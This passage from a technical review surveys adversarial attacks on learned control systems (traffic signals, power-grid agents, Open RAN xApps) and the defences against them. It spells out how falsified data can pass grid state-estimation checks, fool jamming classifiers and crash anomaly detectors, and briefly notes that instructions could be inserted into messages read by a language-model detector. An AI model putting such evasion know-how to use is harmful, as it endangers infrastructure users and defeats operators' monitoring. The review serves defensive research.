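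Chen and colleagues ran this attack continuously for an hour on a simulated copy of a real junction, with half the cars equipped and five-stage planning. Total delay rose by 193%, compared with 35% when they attacked single decisions separately at a generic junction. They attribute the difference mainly to accumulating delays, since a car that misses one green light can miss the next one too. Cars waiting to turn left overflowed their lane and blocked the traffic going straight on. In one run with three-quarters of the cars equipped, this started after about 19 minutes. From then on, 22% of the cars that arrived on one approach took over seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

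### What nobody has tested

The Cologne results cover one junction. In a network of junctions, a false queue would also make the signal send extra cars towards the next junction and hold others back, which could spread the delay or dilute it. The Monaco study covers 30 junctions, but its attackers are drivers trying to save time, so it doesn't show what an attacker trying to jam the network could do.

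All of these attacks took place in simulators. The closest thing to a field trial involved a navigation app. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a cart carrying 99 phones running Google Maps moved slowly along a street. The service inferred heavy congestion and directed drivers elsewhere. False reports can therefore mislead a service in everyday use, but a signal controller receives different data and may have other sensors.

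The most useful missing experiment would test a conventional controller under the same attack at the same junction. Saleh and colleagues compare their controller only with a fixed timer, but many ordinary signals respond to traffic, for example by extending a green while cars keep arriving. If such a signal received its counts by radio, false cars would presumably extend its greens too. The I-SIG results can't show whether a learned or a conventional controller is more vulnerable, because the junctions, attack budgets and measures of delay all differ.

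### Checking the reports

Some proposed defences aim to stop the attacker from learning how the controller behaves. Qu and colleagues suggest updating the controller often, because their colluding cars needed a lot of training. Huang and colleagues suggest adding noise to the signal timings, though this makes the signals somewhat less efficient. Neither defence would help much against an attacker who always reports the maximum, since that attack doesn't require learning how the controller behaves.

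Checking reported queues against physical limits is an easy first defence. A busy lane delivers roughly one car every two seconds, so a queue can grow by about five cars in a ten-second interval. A check on growth would reject a sudden jump from zero to 20, but an attacker could add five cars at a time and reach 20 within 40 seconds. A cap on total length would be even less effective, because 20 queueing cars at 6.56 metres each take up only 131 metres. The controller could also check its inputs against each other. The attacker in Cologne raised the reported queue but didn't change the waiting time, so an empty lane could appear to hold ten cars with no wait at the front. A simple rule would catch that, but the attacker could evade it by falsifying the wait as well.

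Limiting identities works when each false car needs its own certificate. It would stop a car in Monaco from posing as ten cars, although Qu and colleagues warn that privacy concerns could make strict certification difficult. It would not help against a hacked unit that reports the total for an approach, or a single certified car that exploits I-SIG's queue estimate.

Road sensors are harder to fool because the attacker doesn't control them. Suppose vehicles report 20 cars queueing in a lane, the lane gets ten seconds of green, and the loop at the stop line counts one car. The attacker can't fake the missing departures without driving real cars over the loop. The city wastes one green detecting the false reports, but can then ignore their source. Chen and colleagues recommend using existing loops this way and adding cameras if simple counts aren't enough.

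Cameras have a shorter range than radio. They typically cover about 100 metres, while the messages travel more than 300, so the attacker can place a false car beyond their view. Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, extend the check with a model of how drivers follow each other. In free-flowing traffic, it puts the gap between two cars at

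$$s = v\tau + d,$$

where $v$ is the speed limit, $\tau$ is the driver's reaction time and $d$ is the stopping distance. At 18 metres per second, with $\tau = 1.5$ seconds and $d = 7$ metres, the gap is 34 metres. The detector starts from cars that the cameras can confirm and works outwards, estimating where each car should be from the one in front. The further a car's report is from the estimate, the more suspicious it is. The detector then removes the most suspicious cars and reruns the signal planner to see whether they were responsible for a large delay.

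This caught at least 95% of attacks in simulation, with false alarms in at most 7% of cases. If the false-alarm rate applies to each planning decision, a junction that plans about 74 times an hour, as I-SIG did in Huang and colleagues' simulation, could have up to about five false alarms an hour with no attacker present. An operator could hardly revoke a driver's certificate after one alarm, but could wait for several against the same car. The rerun step also relies on I-SIG's estimate of total delay. The Cologne controller outputs only a choice of phase, so its operator would need a separate traffic model to estimate delay. The 95% figure is for two known attacks on I-SIG, and a patient attacker might choose positions that fit the driving model, much as attackers on power grids can choose false measurements that satisfy the grid's equations.

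Eghtesad and colleagues trained a detector against an attacker who adapts to it, but for route guidance rather than traffic signals. The attacker adds false delays to roads to misdirect drivers. The detector sees only the reported travel times and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm, with a penalty for each false alarm. The two sides train against each other, as in Da Dalt and Perrig's method for hardening Elastic Sketch. On three road networks, the strongest attacker still raised total travel time by 24% to 38% over normal. The simulation assumes that all false data stops as soon as the detector correctly raises an alarm. A real operator would have to switch to trusted road sensors or historical averages, which works only if the city has kept its sensors running.

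## Power-grid agents under falsified measurements

A power line that carries too much current overheats and sags, and protective equipment may then disconnect it. Its power shifts to the remaining lines, which can also overload until part of the grid loses power. Congestion management means keeping every line below its limit. Operators can't choose the route electricity takes, because it divides among the available lines according to their physical properties. But they can change how much each generator produces, or switch connections inside a substation so that the power divides differently.

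*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) counts about $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ layouts that switching could produce in a simulated grid with only 36 substations and 59 lines. Nobody can test them all every few minutes, so researchers train reinforcement-learning agents to find good ones. Many use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator developed for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. At each step, usually five minutes of grid time, the agent receives the generation, the load and the flow on each line. It then changes the layout, adjusts a generator or does nothing. A run ends early if the grid fails.

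*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes an agent that advises a human dispatcher. The dispatcher watches the grid, notices a coming overload and receives a recommended action, with its predicted effect and the agent's confidence. The dispatcher can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation, or look for another action using power-flow software.

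### False readings that fit the grid's equations

A control centre doesn't take meter readings at face value. It combines them into an estimate of the grid's state, and discards readings that contradict the rest. In the simplest model, the readings $z$ depend linearly on the state $x$, which consists of the voltage angles at the substations:

$$z = Hx + e.$$

The matrix $H$ follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, and $e$ is measurement error. The estimate is

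$$\hat{x} = Kz, \qquad K = (H^{\top} W H)^{-1} H^{\top} W,$$

where $W$ gives accurate meters more weight. The standard check computes the residual, $z - H\hat{x}$, which is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimated state would produce. It raises an alarm if the size of the residual exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can evade this check completely. The attacker picks any error $c$ and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. Because $KH$ is the identity matrix, the new estimate is

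$$\hat{x}_a = K(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c,$$

and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The estimate moves by exactly $c$ while the residual stays the same, so readings that passed the check before the attack still pass it.

For example, suppose two parallel lines join two substations, and the second always carries twice the power of the first. Then $H = (1, 2)^{\top}$. With equally accurate meters and $c = 5$, the attacker adds 5 to one reading and 10 to the other:

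$$z = (11, 19): \quad \hat{x} = \tfrac{11 + 2 \cdot 19}{5} = 9.8, \quad z - H\hat{x} = (1.2, -0.6)$$

$$z_a = (16, 29): \quad \hat{x}_a = \tfrac{16 + 2 \cdot 29}{5} = 14.8, \quad z_a - H\hat{x}_a = (1.2, -0.6)$$

The residual has size 1.34 in both cases. If the attacker had raised only the second reading by 10, the residual would have grown to 3.13, and a threshold of 2 would have caught the attack.

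The attacker therefore needs to know $H$ and to alter the right meters together, either at the meters or before the readings reach the estimator. Both are difficult because the layout changes with maintenance and faults, control centres normally keep it secret, and many meters are in guarded substations. With $M$ meters and $n$ state variables, an attack always exists if the attacker controls more than $M - n$ meters (both meters in the example). Far fewer can be enough on a large grid, because each reading depends on only a small part of the state. On a simulated 300-bus grid (a bus is a connection point) with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually set one state variable to a chosen false value by compromising ten meters. An attacker who didn't care which variables changed needed only four, and an ordinary PC found a suitable set of false readings in about a tenth of a second.

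Liu and colleagues note that this result is limited because the linear model becomes inaccurate on large grids and because experienced operators may notice that something looks wrong even when the check passes.

### Three ways to disturb the agent

Tjhay and colleagues tested a learned agent by changing what it observes while the simulated grid stays the same. They wrote three programs to do this:

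- The random agent imitates faulty equipment. At each step, it has a set probability of corrupting one more reading, either by setting it to zero or by multiplying it by a random factor. Each fault lasts 30 minutes on average.
- The gradient-estimating agent nudges each input slightly up and down to find out how the score of the controller's preferred action responds. It then changes all the inputs together to lower that score, and repeats this at every step.
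- The learned agent uses reinforcement learning to decide when to attack and how. It can set up to three readings to zero or to a very large number, or alter all the inputs to push the controller towards a particular action.

The gradient-based attack changes each reading by at most 10% of its true value. Tjhay and colleagues took this cap from an earlier study's claim that state estimation can't detect changes up to that size. But the residual check tests whether readings agree with each other, and limiting the size of each change doesn't ensure that they do. In the two-line example, the undetected attack raised the readings by 45% and 53%. Raising the first by 10% and lowering the second by 10% would bring the residual to 3.18 and trigger the alarm. A 10% cap can therefore allow changes that a control centre would catch and exclude much larger ones that it would miss.

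The controller, a published baseline called the "curriculum agent", was tested on the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard grid model. There were 35 runs, each lasting up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks of simulated time. Random faults and the gradient attack mostly left the total reward and the number of steps survived above 90% of normal, but the learned attack reduced both to below 30%.

| Attack | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Area between reward curves, per 1,000 steps | Steps for the grid to return towards its normal state |
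| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 20% chance per step | 6.1 | 47.4 | 331 |
| Random, 40% | 14.8 | 145.9 | 339 |
| Random, 60% | 19.3 | 55.1 | 321 |
| Random, 80% | 26.6 | 111.4 | 288 |
| Random, 100% | 33.7 | 78.0 | 304 |
| Gradient-estimating | 1.7 | 9.8 | 452 |
| Learned | 53.4 | 109.3 | 1,057 |

The gradient attack altered the inputs at every step but changed fewer than two decisions in a thousand, far fewer than occasional random faults did. A tester who ran only this attack would have judged the controller robust. The gradient attack was designed to make the current best action look worse, while the learned attack was designed to reduce reward over the whole run.

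The learned attack could also use readings that the gradient attack could not, such as zero on a busy line or an enormous value. These break the 10% cap, and a dispatcher or a simple range check might well notice them. Tjhay and colleagues don't report how much of the damage came from such readings. The figure of under 30% therefore shows how badly this controller can fail, but an attacker who had to avoid detection might not achieve it.

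The runs also had no human dispatcher, who might have rejected some of the harmful actions. How much a dispatcher would help depends on where they get their information. A dispatcher who checks a recommendation with power-flow software that uses the same false readings may well get the same wrong answer.

### Are the inputs the only way in?

Tjhay and colleagues tested only false observations because they consider the other routes of attack well protected. The model and its reward function are in secure computer systems, and the operator can quickly restore or retrain them. Commands to the grid travel through equipment with high security standards, and an attacker who doesn't know the grid's layout could do little with them.

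Parts of this argument also count against the attacks they did test. The gradient-estimating agent has to query the controller twice for every input value and read the score of its preferred action each time, which an outsider can't do without access to the secure system or a good surrogate. The attacker in Liu and colleagues' proof knows the layout, so a tester who takes undetectable false readings seriously can't dismiss false commands by assuming that attackers don't know it. The operator can also restore a corrupted model only after noticing that something is wrong with it.

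Attackers may be able to change the grid's physical conditions as well as its measurements. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) cites a 2025 disclosure of 46 vulnerabilities in solar inverters and cloud platforms from three large vendors. These could let an attacker take over whole fleets of inverters, which convert solar panels' output for the grid, and change how much power the panels supply. This would be an environment perturbation, which false-reading tests don't cover.

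Restricting the test to inputs is still reasonable for comparing controllers. It doesn't support a claim that the whole system is secure.

### Measuring the damage and the recovery

Tjhay and colleagues proposed their metrics because the EU's AI Act requires robustness without specifying how to measure it. They define "robustness" as maintaining performance under disturbance and "resilience" as recovering from a loss of performance. Let $R^u_k$ and $R^p_k$ be the rewards at step $k$ without and with the disturbance, and let $\Delta_k = R^u_k - R^p_k$ be the gap between them. In the table, $a_k$ is the action without the disturbance and $a'_k$ is the action with it. $S$ is the set of states in which the grid still works, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

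The two agents in the table are hypothetical. Each earns 10 per step without a disturbance, and an attack begins at the second of eight steps. Agent A earns 8 at every step from then on. Agent B earns 2, 4 and 8 at the second, third and fourth steps, and 10 again from the fifth step on.

| Metric | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward lost | $\sum_k \Delta_k$ | 14 | 16 |
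| Share of decisions changed | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathbb{1}[a'_k \ne a_k]$ | 2 of 8 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Steps before grid failure | $\sum_k \mathbb{1}[s_k \in S]$ | 8 (no failure) | 8 (no failure) |
| Reward per action | $\sum_k R^p_k \,/\, \sum_k \mathbb{1}[a'_k \ne \text{do nothing}]$ | 66/3 = 22 | 64/4 = 16 |
| Area between the reward curves | $\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{\Delta_k + \Delta_{k+1}}{2}$ | 13 | 16 |

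Agent A looks more robust, since it lost less reward and changed fewer decisions. Agent B is more resilient because it recovered completely within three steps of its lowest point, while A never did. The ranking by reward lost also depends on the length of the test, because A keeps losing 2 per step and by the tenth step has lost more than B.

The area between the curves, which Tjhay and colleagues list under resilience, doesn't show this difference. It equals the reward lost minus half the first gap and half the last, so it nearly repeats the first row of the table. Recovery time is more informative but can mislead on its own. Tjhay and colleagues count the steps from the lowest reward to the highest reward that follows, which can give zero for A, as if it had recovered at once. So they also report how high the reward climbs again.

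In the paper's results, random faults at 40% rank as worse than the learned attack when measured by area, although the learned attack ended runs much sooner. This is probably because the area is an average per thousand steps, and a grid adds nothing to it after failing. The area also rises and falls as faults become more frequent (47, 146, 55, 111, 78), so 35 runs were probably too few for a stable figure.

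Reward per action rose above 120% of normal under the gradient attack, which Tjhay and colleagues take as a sign of resilience. Total reward hardly changed, though, so the controller must have acted less often. Acting less often saves money if the skipped actions were unnecessary, but it could also leave the grid less prepared for the next fault.

They also measured which inputs most often changed the controller's decision when the gradient attack altered them strongly. These included several line flows and the load at substation 9. An operator could use this list to decide which meters to protect first.

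### Testing and proving under ISO/IEC 24029-2

Tjhay and colleagues relate their metrics to two properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), an international standard on how to prove that a neural network is robust. The share of decisions changed measures stability, which is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs vary over a specified domain. The number of steps before grid failure relates to reachability, which is whether an agent acting in a given environment can end up in a specified set of states after a series of steps. Here, a blackout is the state to avoid. A reachability property can also specify states that the agent must reach, so a designer could express recovery as a return to normal operation within, for example, 50 steps.

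A stability criterion under the standard has to hold across the whole domain. Tjhay and colleagues' 35 runs can't prove that it does, though a single failure among them would disprove it. Proving reachability also requires a model of how the grid responds to each action, which raises the same difficulties as verifying a congestion controller over many steps.

A changed decision does no harm if the old and new switching actions relieve an overload equally well. The standard advises against using stability to assess chaotic systems, and it relies on the tester knowing what the output should be.

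ISO/IEC (2025) have since drafted a third part of the standard, on statistical methods, which fits simulator tests better. The draft warns that sampled sequences can miss some paths to failure, and that the likelihood of the missed paths is difficult to estimate. It recommends sampling for reachability only when the range of possible outputs is small enough to cover, a condition that a grid with $10^{21}$ layouts doesn't meet. It also requires the tester to set the pass threshold before the test. Tjhay and colleagues leave thresholds to future work, so their results compare attacks on one controller but can't certify it. The draft may change before publication.

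### Line disconnections in the early competitions

The first attacks on Grid2Op agents cut power lines instead of falsifying readings. Grid operators have long followed the "N−1" rule, which requires the grid to keep working after losing any single line or power plant. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, built this rule into a competition. Their simulated opponent disconnected one of ten lines for four hours, once a day at a random time, and favoured lines that were more heavily loaded than usual.

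Omnes and colleagues then ran agents from this competition, which included the opponent, and from an earlier one, which did not. They tested the agents both with and without the opponent. An agent that does nothing scores 0, and one that completes a scenario scores at least 80. The best agent from this competition scored 71 without the opponent and 61 with it, while an agent from the earlier competition fell from 58 to 19. This suggests that training against disconnections helped, although Omnes and colleagues note that they had only one strong agent from the earlier competition to compare.

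Pan and colleagues replaced the random opponent with a learned one, which chose the most damaging line to cut, at most once every 50 steps. The winner of the competition that included the opponent survived 864 steps with no cuts, 104 with random cuts and 7 with learned cuts. An attacker didn't need the target's parameters, since one trained on the winner of the other 2020 competition reduced another team's agent from 451 steps to 98. The second team's agent scored much lower than the winner without an attack but higher under attack, so choosing the winner would have meant choosing the more fragile agent.

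Retraining the agent against the learned attacker raised its survival from 46 steps to 333 under attack, and from 738 to 864 without an attack. Retraining it against random cuts instead lowered its survival against the learned attacker from 46 steps to 24. Pan and colleagues never trained a new attacker against the retrained agent, so 333 steps may overstate how long it would survive against an attacker that adapted to it.

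Cutting a line perturbs the environment, so these experiments provide little evidence about false data. Researchers still use opponents that cut lines, but not in every test. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) tests its controller on three grids and includes an adversary only on the largest.

### False data since 2025

Recent work has moved towards falsified readings. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) proposes training a voltage controller on falsified states, with a limit on the size of the falsification. Such a limit, like the 10% cap, doesn't identify which false readings would pass a control centre's check.

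Another approach, moving-target defence, makes undetected attacks harder to construct. The operator deliberately varies the electrical properties of some lines, so that an attacker who knows the old $H$ computes the wrong false data. Suppose the second line in the earlier example now carries 2.5 times as much as the first. An attacker who still adds 5 and 10 raises the residual from 1.30 to 2.23, above the threshold of 2. *ROAM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to run such a defence. Its public data include 1,000 training and 500 evaluation attacks built to pass the standard check. These attacks would also be a better starting point for testing Grid2Op agents than a fixed percentage cap.

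Xia tested what happens when a safety check relies on the same false data as the controller. The test used a simulated local network with 26 solar installations, where too much solar output pushes the voltage over its limit. For each request to raise the output, the check estimates the grid's state and predicts the resulting voltage. It approves the request if the predicted voltage stays within the limit and the readings look consistent, whether the request came from a person, an optimisation program or a learned controller.

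The attacker controls all the reports from the solar installations and knows the operator's model and readings. Xia used the full nonlinear model of the grid, in which $a = Hc$ holds only approximately, but the attack still worked. The local network has few other measurements of each installation's output, so the estimate mostly follows the report. Changing a typical report of solar power by one unit changes its residual by only about 0.01. Under attack, the check approved 95% of the unsafe requests.

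Xia's remedy is a check that uses voltage readings from customers' smart meters, which reach the operator through a separate channel. It adds the predicted rise in voltage to each reading and compares the sum with the limit. The check approved only 3.1% of the unsafe requests, but also rejected 22% of the safe ones, all of them within 1% of the limit. Xia deliberately generated requests close to the limit, so both error rates would probably be lower in ordinary operation.

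When the operator fed the independent meter readings into the state estimator with all the other measurements, 32% of unsafe requests were approved, compared with 8% when it used the same readings in a separate check that rejected equally many safe requests. The estimator probably did worse because it blends good readings with false ones.

Xia then adapted the attack to each defence and found a weakness in the separate check. If an installation falsely reports that it is near full output, it seems to have little room to produce more, so the predicted rise is too small. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the limits the operator had set instead of the reported output. With that change, adapted attacks got 20% of unsafe requests past the separate check and 78% past the estimator with the added readings.

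## Mobile networks: controllers that share a database with third-party software

A mobile phone connects through a base station, and the base stations form the radio access network, or RAN. Traditionally, one vendor supplied each base station as a closed unit. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body, writes specifications that split the base station into parts with open interfaces, so an operator can combine equipment and software from different companies. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) reports 14 commercial projects and 26 field trials worldwide as of May 2024.

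The Open RAN design includes a controller platform that hosts small applications called xApps, which third parties can write. An xApp reads measurements, makes a decision and sends an instruction to the base station, all within 10 milliseconds to one second. A slower platform hosts rApps, whose decisions may be minutes or hours apart.

The xApps depend on each other's data. For example, to steer traffic between cells, one xApp collects measurements from the base stations and stores them in a shared database. Another reads them and predicts the data rate a phone would get in each nearby cell, and a third uses the predictions to pick a cell. If every xApp can overwrite the stored measurements, each one can influence what the others do.

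### Four ways in

Dayaratne and colleagues list four ways to attack such a system:

- A fake base-station unit connects to the controller and reports false measurements.
- Fake phones do the same from the other end. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a botnet of hijacked phones.
- A jammer transmits radio interference. This is an environment perturbation, since the base station measures the poor conditions correctly.
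- A malicious xApp changes measurements after they have reached the database.

The published experiments concentrate on malicious xApps. Dayaratne and colleagues justify this focus by the attack's low cost, since the attacker needs no radio equipment, only software that an operator will install. They point out that malicious apps get into phone app stores despite checks. The comparison with app stores may make the attack look too easy, because an operator can examine a few xApps much more closely than a store can examine millions of apps. But a digital signature on an xApp doesn't show that its code is harmless. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) note in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* that an attacker could compromise an honest vendor, or hide code that stays dormant until the operator has approved the xApp.

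The experiments assume that the malicious xApp can read and overwrite the data its victim uses. Dayaratne and colleagues support this with a study by the Alliance's own security group, which found that the databases lacked authentication or authorisation. They also assume that the xApp can send commands to base stations, but an xApp with that permission could do harm directly, without feeding false data to another xApp. False data matters most when the attacker can write to the database but can't control the function being targeted.

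### Hiding a jammer

*Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (Sapavath, Kim and colleagues, 2023) first demonstrated this kind of attack. The target xApp classifies radio interference from an image of the received signal. If it detects a sweeping tone, the base station switches to a slower but more robust way of encoding data. If it detects a steady tone, the base station changes frequency, and if it detects no interference, the base station does nothing. The malicious xApp had access to the classifier's parameters and used a gradient attack to alter the stored images. On simulated signals, changing each pixel by at most 4% cut accuracy from 99.9% to zero. The average capacity of a simulated 5G network also fell.

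Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, attacked two classifiers that detect jamming, using real radio equipment with one phone, one base station and one jammer. One classifier reads a spectrogram, an image of signal strength across time and frequency. The other reads four performance measurements: signal quality, data rate, error rate and the encoding in use. With the change to each input limited to 0.1, the spectrogram classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to zero and the other's fell from 97.9% to 3.7%. In a three-minute transmission with the jammer on for the second half, the attacks reduced throughput and increased errors.

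### Why lost accuracy is not lost service

Both papers plot the effect on service as curves, without a summary number to compare with the fall in accuracy. The effect on service can differ greatly from the fall in accuracy, partly because an attack has to change the data before the victim reads it.

Gajjar and colleagues attacked the spectrogram classifier as a black box, using surrogate models to compute changes to the spectrograms. With a large surrogate, DenseNet, each change took four seconds to compute, so 87.5% of spectrograms reached the classifier unaltered. With the smaller MobileNet, each change took 1.4 seconds, and 64.5% arrived unaltered. As an alternative, they computed a single change in advance and added it to every spectrogram.

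The last column of the table estimates accuracy in operation. It assumes that the classifier is always right about unaltered spectrograms and that the precomputed change is applied to every spectrogram.

| Attack, with a limit of 0.5 per pixel | Accuracy on altered spectrograms | Share altered in time | Estimated accuracy in operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet, new change for each spectrogram | 22% | 12.5% | 90% |
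| MobileNet, new change for each spectrogram | 38% | 35.5% | 78% |
| MobileNet, one precomputed change | 60% | 100% | 60% |

The attack that looks weakest on stored data does the most damage in operation. The network tests support this, since the precomputed change degraded service more consistently than the slower MobileNet attack. Chiejina and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind. Their one-step gradient attack hurt the network slightly more than the five-step version, which they attribute to the extra time the five steps took.

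Accuracy also counts all wrong answers equally, though some do more harm than others. In Chiejina and colleagues' network, the base station adapts its encoding to conditions when the xApp reports a jammer, and otherwise uses the fastest encoding. If the xApp misses a jammer, the base station keeps using the fastest encoding, which the link can't support. A false alarm probably does little harm, because on a clear link the adaptive setting should also choose a fast encoding.

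The damaging error can occur only while a jammer is transmitting, so an attacker has to supply one or wait for one. That weakens the argument that a malicious xApp is the easy option. The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, a base station that always adapts its encoding. It wouldn't need the xApp's output, so this attack couldn't affect it.

Gajjar and colleagues' second target provides better evidence of harm to service. It is an rApp that saves power by switching off some cells when demand is low. Each area has one coverage cell, which stays on, and two capacity cells, which the rApp controls. This attack needs no jammer. The rApp also decides slowly, so the attacker has more time to compute a change to its inputs.

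Gajjar and colleagues measured how often the attack changed the controller's decision and how often it produced the specific wrong decision the attacker wanted. With the largest allowed change to the input, attacks planned on two different surrogates each altered about 90% of decisions, but one produced the intended decision 69% of the time and the other 59%. An attack planned on a third surrogate, with a smaller allowed change, altered 23% of decisions and never produced the intended one. In a network emulator, the attack switched off two of six capacity cells at a busy time. Their users moved to the coverage cell and throughput dropped suddenly, so service slowed but did not fail.

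### Look-alike letters in control messages

Some xApps try to detect attacks by reading the messages that phones and the network exchange to set up connections. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens if a malicious xApp replaces letters in the stored messages with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "С" for a Latin "C".

Dayaratne and colleagues used 1,016 messages, 20 of them from denial-of-service attacks, and altered five. Ten versions of a conventional detector, an autoencoder trained on normal messages, all crashed at the first altered message because the software that turns messages into numbers had no code for the unfamiliar letters. The researchers acknowledge that error handling could prevent the crash, but warn that the detector might then skip the altered messages.

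A simple check could avoid that. The phone standards define the valid message names, so an xApp could treat any other name as a sign of tampering and raise an alarm.

They instead proposed a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no additional training. It processed every message in 0.03 to 0.07 seconds, well within the one-second limit, but detected attacks poorly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.087 to 0.319 depending on how many earlier messages it received. The autoencoders mostly scored above 0.75 on unaltered messages. A detector that caught all 20 attacks would have to raise about 85 false alarms to score as low as 0.319. Flagging every message as an attack would score about 0.04.

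The test shows that the language model doesn't crash on strange letters. The scores cover all the messages together, so they don't show whether the model recognises the altered attacks. An attacker who can edit the messages could also insert instructions to the model, and the test didn't include this kind of attack.

### What the specifications require

The Alliance's specifications now require access control on the database. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025), the European standards body's edition of an Alliance document, requires the platform to authenticate each xApp, authorise its access and support OAuth 2.0, in which software presents a token specifying what it may do. As a guideline, each xApp should have only the permissions it needs, but the platform determines what those are.

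The same document requires the controller to check that values from base stations are valid. A malicious xApp can change those values in the database after that check, so the xApps that read them would need to check them again.

O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) reports that its security group strengthened the requirements for minimal permissions in 2025. The February 2026 edition, version 14.0, makes minimal permissions mandatory for programming interfaces and requires vendors to sign their applications. Software supply chain protections, which help defend against malicious xApps, need further specifications.

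An operator can meet these requirements and still give an xApp too much access. If the xApp's role lets it write data it only needs to read, Gajjar and colleagues' attack works with valid credentials. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) says precise permissions are difficult to set because the specifications define hundreds of parameters, and frequent updates soon make fixed permissions outdated or too broad. It suggests granting permissions by task instead. *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for ORAN RIC Applications* (2026) recommends that operators also demand evidence of where an application and its components came from, in a form they can check before or during use.

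### Hardening the model or restricting who can write

Chiejina and colleagues tried to make the classifier itself more robust through distillation. They first trained a "teacher" network, then trained a second network of the same design partly on the teacher's probabilities. A temperature $T$ softens these probabilities:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $z_i$ is the network's score for answer $i$. With scores of 4 and 0, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at $T=1$, but 55% and 45% at $T=20$. The softer targets are meant to make the second network's answers less sensitive to small input changes. Under attack, distillation restored accuracy to 96% for spectrograms and 98.3% for performance measurements.

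Chiejina and colleagues found distillation more effective than adversarial training, while Gajjar and colleagues mostly found the opposite. For adversarial training, Chiejina and colleagues used changes of only 0.02, a fifth of the largest attack they tested, whereas Gajjar and colleagues used seven sizes from 0.02 to 0.5. Neither defence stopped Gajjar and colleagues' attack on the spectrogram classifier, but the average change had to be larger than for the undefended model, by 0.05 to beat distillation and by 0.16 to beat adversarial training. Gajjar and colleagues suggest that distillation failed because the surrogate matched the defended model's decisions closely enough for the attacker to use it to plan the attack.

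More fundamentally, an xApp with write access doesn't have to keep its changes small. It could replace the latest spectrogram with one recorded before the jammer started. Even a perfect classifier would then report no jammer, because the spectrogram it received contains none. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) proposes checking measurements for implausible values and unusual changes over time. These checks might expose an old spectrogram, but a careful attacker could alter the related measurements too.

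Allowing only the xApp that collects measurements to write them would prevent other xApps from changing them. The collector could also sign and time-stamp each record, so that readers can reject altered or old copies. There seems to be time for this within the one-second limit, since Chiejina and colleagues' full control cycle took 56 milliseconds with performance measurements and 546 milliseconds with spectrograms.

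The table compares the two remedies. Its entries follow from how each remedy works, because these experiments did not test them side by side.

| Attack | After hardening the model | After restricting and signing writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary xApp makes small changes to measurements | Harder, but still possible | Blocked |
| An ordinary xApp substitutes an old, genuine record | Still works | Blocked |
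| An ordinary xApp inserts look-alike letters | Still works if the software crashes before the model runs | Blocked |
| The collecting xApp itself is malicious | Small changes become harder; large ones still work | Still works |
| Fake phones or base-station units send false measurements | Small changes become harder; large ones still work | Still works |
| An attacker uses readable data to copy a model or time a jammer | Still works | Still works |
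| An xApp sends harmful commands that it is authorised to send | Still works | Still works |

Write restrictions therefore block the attacks in these experiments, unless the malicious xApp is the one that collects the data. *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) describes how a legitimate subscriber to the network's statistics could use them to guide a jammer without writing anything to the database. Limiting what xApps and outside subscribers can read would help against this attack.

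Measurements from phones and base-station units can be false, so they need to be checked before they reach the database. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026), which maps published attacks and defences, finds that most proposed defences protect the controller platform, while the infrastructure below it is much less studied.

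## Availability: when extra load on a learned system becomes an outage

Gajjar and colleagues' attack on a power-saving controller slowed a mobile network but did not bring it down. Whether such an attack causes an outage depends largely on how much capacity the system had to spare. An adversary who can influence a learned system's inputs can use up that spare capacity in three ways:

- Wrong decisions waste it, for example when a controller sends heavy jobs to weak machines while strong ones stand idle.
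- Some inputs make the model itself compute for longer, such as a prompt that draws out a language model's answer.
- Some inputs make the model pass work to a resource that other people share.

A limit on the number of requests may stop none of these, because the attacker doesn't necessarily send more requests than an ordinary user.

### A queue close to its limit

Suppose a service receives 100 requests a second. A small model answers 90% of them and forwards the other 10% to a server that can handle 15 a second. With arrival rate $\lambda$ and service rate $\mu$, the simplest queueing model gives the mean time at the server, including the wait, as

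$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} = \frac{1}{15 - 10} = 0.2 \text{ seconds}.$$

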